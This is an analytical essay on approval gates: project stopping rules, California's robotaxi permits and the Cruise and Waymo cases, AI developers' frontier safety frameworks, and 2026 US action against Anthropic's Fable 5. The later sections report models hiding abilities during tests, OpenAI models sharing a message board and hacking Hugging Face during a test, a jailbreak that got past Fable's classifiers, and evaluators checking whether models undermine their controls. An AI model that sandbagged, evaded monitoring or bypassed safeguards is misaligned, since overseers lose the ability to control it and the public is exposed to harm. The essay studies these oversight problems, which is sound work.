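*Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) later found that it was better to keep the original decision makers when their first decision was presented as a real option, meaning that the company pays for one step and gets the right, but not the obligation, to take the next. These people took later bad news more seriously and were less likely to persist. Perhaps they were expecting that they might have to stop. If so, a company with no outsider to call on could still improve its gates by describing the first approval as permission to find something out.

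Companies can address the budget problem by releasing money one stage at a time. Gupta and colleagues would have each gate release or block the budget for the next phase. Cooper would allow a "go" only if the company can assign the people at the same meeting. Under either rule, projects again stop by default, because without a decision they don't get the money or people for the next stage.

Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, found that firms that drop projects during development tend to decide on funding in stages, employ dedicated portfolio managers and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently. Their data covered more than 1,400 firms, according to ESMT Berlin's *Have you placed your bets on the winners?* The finding is a correlation, and these firms also run more projects, which makes any single one easier to give up. Sony Ericsson's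 process was also meant to keep early commitments small, but its projects still escalated.

A company can also require a certain number of terminations. Cooper describes a firm whose 16 active projects needed the equivalent of about 61 full-time staff but had only 26. Two projects with executive sponsors were using about two-thirds of those staff. The firm ranked all 16 projects, kept the top six, which it had enough staff for, and put the other ten on hold. This only required people to argue that some projects were worse than others, not that any particular project was bad.

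A quota for stopping projects is a reasonable way to allocate engineers but a poor way to judge safety. It stops some projects even when all of them are sound, and it lets the least dangerous through even when all of them are dangerous. Managers could also keep a few weak projects going so that they can cancel those to meet the quota.

Companies can address the fear of blame more directly by rewarding people for stopping projects. Biyalogorsky and colleagues quote a former chief executive of Kodak who counted a team as a success if it rightly gave up on its own idea. He called one such project "the world's fastest failure". This only works if the team believes the praise will still count when the company decides on promotions.

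## California's permits for self-driving cars

A company that wants to sell driverless taxi rides in California needs approval from two state agencies, neither of which has a financial stake in the project. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers. A self-driving car is an AI system that acts without a person approving each move, and California allows these cars more independence in steps.

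### Three stages and two agencies

A company first tests with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and can take over at any moment. It then tests with nobody in the driver's seat. The last stage is deployment, which means use on public roads outside a testing programme. California has allowed testing with a driver since 2014 and the other two stages since April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018).

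The DMV proposed new rules in April 2025 and adopted them a year later. The table shows the test distances the rules require for a driverless service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| DMV permit | Test miles needed first | Passenger service the CPUC can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None | Free rides |
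| Testing without a driver | 50,000 with a safety driver (500,000 for heavy trucks) | Free rides |
| Deployment | 50,000 without a driver (500,000 for heavy trucks) | Paid rides |

According to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a company needs the matching DMV permit before it can get a CPUC permit. For driverless service, it must also submit a plan for protecting passengers.

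The DMV decides whether to allow deployment mainly by judging whether the driving system poses an unreasonable risk. The company submits a safety case arguing that it doesn't, much as a British nuclear operator would, and the DMV can ask outside experts to check the argument. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company can't deploy its cars until the DMV approves. An application that the DMV sends back for more work expires a year after the company first submitted it, unless the DMV has approved it by then. A deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up.

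### Widening the limits

Each permit applies only within an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is designed to drive. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Cruise, which General Motors controlled, charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. Earlier that year it had let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides with a safety driver. Mondaq's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* notes that neither company could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain under those permits.

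A company can widen these limits one at a time. Under the 2026 deployment rules, it needs the DMV's approval to add:

- a new area
- a new type of road, such as freeways
- new days or hours
- weather or other conditions that the permit excluded
- a speed more than 15 miles per hour above the approved maximum
- a new model of car
- a different level of automation.

For each application, the company must update its safety case and test for at least 25,000 miles across the conditions it wants to drive in. Suppose a robotaxi company has permission for city streets at night and wants to add daytime and freeways. If it adds daytime first and the cars start blocking school traffic, the DMV knows which permission to take back. The rules also let the company ask for both at once, but then it is harder to tell which change caused a problem, as when several software changes are released together.

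The list of changes that require a new application has gaps. A car approved for 35 miles per hour could go to 50 without a new application, although a crash at 50 involves about twice the energy. The list also omits larger fleets and new versions of the driving software, which may change more in a year than the map does.

### What 50,000 miles can show

American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash for every 500,000 miles. A driverless car that crashed as often would have about a 10% chance of having one in a 50,000-mile test. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 37% chance of finishing the test without one. Deaths are much rarer, at about one for every 80 million miles, so the test provides almost no evidence about how often they would occur.

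The requirement is also quick to meet, since 100 test cars driving 100 miles a day would finish in five days. It keeps out a company that has hardly driven on public roads, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for how well the cars drive. Most of the evidence about serious crashes has to come after deployment, when the cars are driving millions of miles.

### Cruise in 2023

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected, partly because driverless cars kept getting in the way of fire crews. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023), the city had asked for safety requirements first and expansion in increments. One commissioner who voted yes, a former Cruise lawyer, acknowledged that the commission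 did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck. The DMV had Cruise halve its fleet, which numbered 300 cars before the cut, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). The company kept its permission to drive throughout the city.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly concluded that something had struck the car from the side, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

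Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the video its officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned about the dragging later from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. In January 2024, a law firm hired to investigate reported that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some of them from seeing the dragging. It also reported that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no intentional deception. Even by the firm's account, Cruise knew about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, and left officials to notice it in the video.

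On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first stage.

Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. The penalties came in 2024:

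- $112,500 to the CPUC
- $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator
- $500,000 in a criminal case, in which Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had not regained its driverless permits by then.

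### What the gates missed

No realistic amount of testing would have produced this exact crash. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible when something goes wrong, and under the deployment rules companies describe how a car will do it after a system failure. A reviewer could still have asked how the car would know that nobody was underneath, a question that belongs in the safety case California now requires.

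A clearer weakness in the rules was that the DMV required less crash reporting after deployment, when more people were exposed to the cars. A summary of the older system by SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, lists crash reports as a condition of testing permits but not of deployment permits. Companies still had to report crashes to NHTSA. The 2026 rules expand collision reporting.

California's permit rules leave an odd gap in the data that must be recorded. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a recorder that keeps sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, while the disputed part of the Cruise case came after the collision. The DMV can demand other data and video, but it first has to know there is something to ask for.

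The suspension took every driverless Cruise car off California's roads in a day. The fines, about $2.1 million in total, would not have done that to a company spending billions. But the suspension came 22 days after the crash. A regulator with the power to stop cars immediately can't use it until it learns of a reason to, and in this case most of the regulator's information came from the company.

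The DMV's second ground was a stronger reason for the suspension than the crash, because a regulator that relies on a company's evidence has little left to judge by once it stops trusting the company. If the DMV had acted on the crash alone, there would be a good argument that it was too harsh, since a human driver caused the first collision and fled.

### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo received a driverless testing permit in 2018 and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco almost five years later. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The DMV approved a much larger operating area that month, but the CPUC did not approve it until 14 August 2026. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the area also includes Sacramento and Southern California down to the Mexican border, and that Waymo planned to expand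 gradually, with San Diego an early priority.

In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week. By November it served 13 areas across the country, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), or 15, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

Waymo's safety record looks good overall. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The researchers work for Waymo, but they published their method, and outsiders can check their findings against crash reports to NHTSA. At the human rate, less than one death would be expected over that distance, so the study couldn't show whether the cars prevent deaths. It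 also compared driving on ordinary streets, so it is poor evidence about freeways.

An average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could illegally pass stopped school buses, where children may be crossing. NHTSA had begun investigating in October. In January 2026 it opened another investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and Waymo said the car had braked to under 6 miles per hour before impact.

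### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Potter reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, and that the ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state that year. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that one car also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic.

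The DMV called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard". Its testing rules define this as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep operating until an investigation is complete. The definition lets the DMV act before it knows the cause, which the FAA was slow to do with the 737 MAX. Waymo can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the ban stays in force meanwhile. To end the ban, Waymo has to convince the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

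The ban covers both Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo can't test empty cars on freeways either. It can still carry passengers on city streets. The 2026 rules expressly allow such partial restrictions, including cuts to fleet size, area and hours, or requiring a person in the car again. A regulator may be quicker to ban a company from one type of road than to shut down its whole business, though two cases can't establish that.

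### The lighter route in Texas

Under a 2017 Texas law, a company could put driverless cars on the road without a state permit if the cars were insured, carried a recorder and could obey traffic law. Cities could not add their own rules. In 2025 the legislature added a state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. The authorisation relies largely on the company's own certifications and requires no minimum test mileage, but the state can suspend or restrict it.

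In June 2025 Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat and nobody behind the wheel. When it started a ride service in the San Francisco area the next month, it had to keep a person in the driver's seat because it had only the first of California's three DMV permits.

The difference was larger for trucks. California did not allow driverless heavy trucks until 2026, while the technology advanced significantly in Texas, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although Texas had not required one.

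California will now benefit from some of that experience, because a truck company can drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles required for each stage in other states if it gives California the same reports. Texas has also benefited from California's decisions. Cruise's national halt in 2023 took its cars off the road in Austin and Houston, and when California banned Waymo from its freeways, the company also paused freeway rides in Austin, Phoenix and Miami. This influence makes it hard to compare the two states' systems by their crash rates, even before allowing for different roads and weather.

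Texas got driverless trucks sooner than California, where the second approval alone delayed the expansion of Waymo's service area by about nine months. But officials in Austin had little power when something went wrong. In November 2025, the school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, because violations had continued after a software fix. Waymo declined. Under California's current rules, the DMV could order the same restriction by reducing the operating hours allowed by the company's permit.

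## The gates AI companies set for themselves

Waymo needs permission from two state agencies before it can sell a driverless ride, but AI developers wrote most of the gates on frontier models themselves, in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own by May 2024. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Each company still sets its own thresholds, and it can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

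### How a framework works

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

1. The company writes down a capability threshold, such as giving significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make and release such a weapon.
2. It tests for that capability. Nobody can run the real experiment, so the company uses substitutes, such as exam questions about viruses or trials in which novices write a plan with or without the model. It tries to set the warning level low enough that the tests trigger before the model reaches the threshold.
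3. If the model reaches the threshold, certain safeguards must be in place. Some prevent misuse, such as a filter that blocks answers about growing a pathogen. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the filter.
4. Staff write up the results, and a named executive or committee decides whether to go ahead.

A drug or a reactor passes its gate by doing well on tests. But a high score on tests of dangerous capabilities means an AI model is more dangerous, so its gate depends on its safeguards, which are harder to judge. The control room at the Vogtle nuclear plant had a numerical limit of 10 cubic feet of outside air per minute, while OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds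 of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not quantify "sufficiently".

### Three frameworks compared

Companies revise these documents often. The table compares Anthropic's policy as rewritten in February 2026, OpenAI's as rewritten in April 2025 and Google DeepMind's as expanded in September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with formal thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research |
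| Who decides | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | A corporate governance body that the framework does not name |
| Outside review | Of the company's risk reports, in some circumstances | When the company judges it warranted and feasible | Optional |
| If competitors are less careful | Promises to delay only if it leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant | May relax its own requirements | May not adopt the safeguards unless others do |

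In all three companies, the people who decide on a release also gain from it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in May 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who also led its science. Similarly, Mulloy both ran the shuttle booster project and waived its launch constraint. OpenAI has more layers of review, but its board committee can overrule a decision only if it knows about the problem.

OpenAI's clause about competitors is the most detailed. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

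The argument for such a clause is that an attacker will use the least protected model. If one company sells a model that explains how to attack a power grid, a second company's strict filter prevents little extra harm. But every company can reason this way about the others. Suppose three companies each block 99% of dangerous requests, and one drops to 90% to please its customers, which lets through ten times as many. The second can then do the same because the first did, and the third because both did, although nobody has decided that 90% is safe. This would be normalised deviance, as with the shuttle's O-rings, but across an industry.

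Vague wording can also let a company waive a requirement without recording that it did so. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a US watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI was treating the programming model as highly capable at hacking. It replied that the requirement covered only models that could also act alone for long periods, and called its own wording ambiguous. OpenAI may well have meant this when it wrote the rule, but it settled the rule's meaning when it already had a model to release.

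### What the companies tightened and loosened

Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework in 2025. It added the threshold for manipulation and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite tightened some parts of its framework and loosened others. It added research on newer dangers, such as models that hide their abilities during tests, but it stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and introduced the clause about competitors.

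Anthropic made the largest change. Under its earlier policy, the company promised to withhold a model, or pause training, if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Halting was therefore the default, with an exception in case competitors were reckless. The February 2026 version replaced that promise with the narrower one in the table. In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of its safety goals.

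Kaplan told *Time* that stopping while others went ahead wouldn't help anyone. In June Quartz (2026) reported the company's fuller argument that a single lab that paused would only change who led the field. The company argued that a credible slowdown would need several leading labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

Anthropic also had a practical reason. Researchers at RAND, a US think tank, had concluded that a company could not reach the highest level of security without government help. A criterion that nobody can meet either becomes a permanent ban or gets rewritten. But a promise to stop matters most when a company is level with its competitors and wants to keep up, and the new version does not cover that situation. In the product experiments, some managers ignored stopping rules they had written themselves, which suggests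 that the risk of continuing past a stopping point is an ordinary one.

### The third safeguard level in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards it had never used before. The threshold for these safeguards was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but it could not rule that out as it had for every earlier model.

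One of its tests shows why. Participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. The groups were small, and each average had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The true ratio could plausibly have been as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38), which would be fairly reassuring, or as high as 6 (76 divided by 12), which would be alarming.

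When a test is this inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof, as it did before the Challenger launch. Anthropic's policy required the company to show that the model was below the threshold, so the doubt led to stronger safeguards. These included filters that screened questions and answers for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic kept the old level of safeguards for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, which it released the same day. In July, OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about biological risks for its ChatGPT agent.

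This was an easier decision than cancelling a launch, because the company could still sell the model. Anthropic had also made the gate a little easier to pass eight days before the release, when it changed the policy so that level 3 security no longer had to protect the weights from sophisticated insiders. The change is defensible, since an employee with legitimate access is much harder to stop than an outside hacker. But Anthropic could make it without anyone else's agreement, whereas the regulator's staff reviewed Entergy's reasons when it raised a limit partway through its power increase at Vermont Yankee.

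### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available. The model was unusually good at finding security holes and writing programs to exploit them. In one test on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos also found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

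Anthropic gave access to the model to about a dozen large partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair security holes before attackers had a comparable tool. This staged access differs from a canary release because Anthropic chose the first users for what they could fix. Customers of companies outside the group had to wait for protection. Sceptics also noted that calling a model "too dangerous to release" helps to promote it.

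Anthropic stated that its policy had not required it to restrict the model. The policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so the best-known case of a company holding back a model in 2026 was decided outside the policy's gates. NASA's weather rules also leave unlisted hazards to the launch director. Anthropic's leaders used their judgement sensibly, but with a written rule, outsiders would have known beforehand what to expect from the company, and from its competitors if they had similar rules.

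Access was also hard to limit. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised users had reached the model through a contractor's systems. And the restriction only delayed public access to models of this kind. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, among the publicly available models that Anthropic released on 9 November.

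### Why a gate at release comes late

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. For the first time, the company had held a model back for a 24-hour review of its behaviour before allowing wide internal use. The review was short, but it came before those six weeks of use, whereas a decision about public release would have come after them.

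Internal use matters because developers use their models to build AI. Quartz reported that in a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the typical respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, gives it to its engineers in February and tests it for release in June. By June the model has been writing the company's code for four months, perhaps including the code that trains its successor. If it tended to insert hidden flaws, refusing to release it would protect customers but leave the flaws in the company's code.

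In their 2025 primer on internal deployment, Stix and colleagues worried that a company could lose control of models that speed up AI research, because each model could influence the next while few people outside the company knew about it. They also worried that a small group inside the company could gain a great deal of power from systems that nobody else had. They recommended that frameworks explicitly cover internal use, specify who may use a model and for what, and give these decisions to an oversight board. As one precedent, they cited prototype aircraft, which need a certificate before their first flight.

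Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own controls, such as monitoring that covers every place the model runs. Testers who receive only a copy of the model can't check that coverage.

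OpenAI had a problem of this kind during training in 2026. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how the company trained models that for months shared what amounted to a message board. OpenAI detected this only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. A check just before public release would have come after both the months of sharing and the hack.

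The frameworks do cover some of what happens inside the company. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models that reach its top threshold, Critical, which is set very high. California's law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they don't have to wait for a reply.

### The pause and the delay of November 2026

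On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several delays at once:

- The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests.
- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It had put off pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

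News reports sometimes confused delays to training with delays to release. Anthropic's six-week delay applies to training, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes it as a delay to a public release. Models already on sale remained available.

Anthropic said the training delay was meant to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, to safety and security work. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails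 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete halt because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits. He argues for developing AI slowly enough to steer it. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

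Training is due to start in January, but Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Training therefore stays off by default, as it should at a hold point, but the test is whether the company itself is satisfied. Anthropic had used something closer to a proper gate a few months earlier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Even so, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

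Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic loses by the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause announced so publicly. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors evidently weren't alarmed, although Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend.

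*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI might advance. The figure is so low because research continues during the delay. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale work would recover some of the lost time, though "far from all". Lifland thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect, and any such forecast is very uncertain. The estimate also covers only lost speed, and the delay would be worth more than three days if the company used those six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

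Amodei calls the strategy behind the delay a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic stays at the frontier and its good practices put pressure on competitors to copy them. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also induces competitors to race towards superintelligence. He thinks the strategy isn't worth this, because the practices at the "top" are still "woefully inadequate". He also complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't.

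A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic by arguing that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The conclusion follows from those numbers, but they are guesses. The commenter also assumes that competitors' speed is fixed, though Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

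A number fixed in advance would make the next delay easier to judge. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. A model that typically gives the right word a one in eight chance has a loss of 2.08, and one that gives it a one in six chance has a loss of 1.79. Companies could agree, for example, not to train models to a loss below 1.79 until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone.

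Engineers can roughly predict loss before a training run starts, so this gate could come much earlier than one at release. Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore keep its model's loss above the limit and still make the model much better at hacking.

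### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee. CyberScoop names three that have started: METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and the consulting firm Accenture. Using internal data and staff interviews unavailable to outsiders, METR has already published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

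Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of employee-level access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one agreement, under which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors. Their access will be limited to an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour.

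These arrangements address the problem of late evaluation, because evaluators can examine models during training and internal use. Apollo also obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers can find out if OpenAI keeps Apollo's staff away from something important. Nobody outside Boeing could easily have learned what the company's delegated reviewers knew about MCAS.

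But the evaluators have no authority to stop a training run or a release. In construction terms, they are at a witness point, not a hold point. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. Amodei had compared METR's role to bank supervision, but Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

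Publicity can put some pressure on a company to follow its evaluators' advice. An AI company that trained a model after its evaluators had publicly advised against it would have to explain itself, much like a drug company that overruled its trial's monitoring board. However, a monitoring board has a stopping boundary set in advance, while an AI evaluator who finds something worrying may have to argue about how worrying it is. Amodei's proposal for legislation would require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, but it would give the government, rather than the evaluators, the power to block training, internal use or release.

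## US government control of AI releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw a model that was already on sale, although Congress had never passed a law for blocking AI releases. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order under which companies would not need the government's permission to release a model.

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave officials 60 days to do two things.

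Officials had to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides which models are above it. Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

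By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The order also gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so a developer that hands over its model has no legal claim to an answer.

In construction terms, the order creates a witness point, because the developer can release the model regardless of what the inspectors find. The order has no provision for what should happen if the NSA finds something alarming on day 29.

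### Ninety minutes to withdraw Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that blocked requests for help with hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government was among the testers who had spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards before the launch.

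Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

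Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials. According to one official, the administration spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

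Anthropic had not taken the two models down when it received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

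### What each side said about the threat

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. By his account, the letter was a reluctant last resort (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Officials were also already worried about who had access to an earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. The jailbreak may therefore have been as much an opportunity to impose the controls as the reason for them.

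Anthropic said that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws, and that this revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. The company later tested other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

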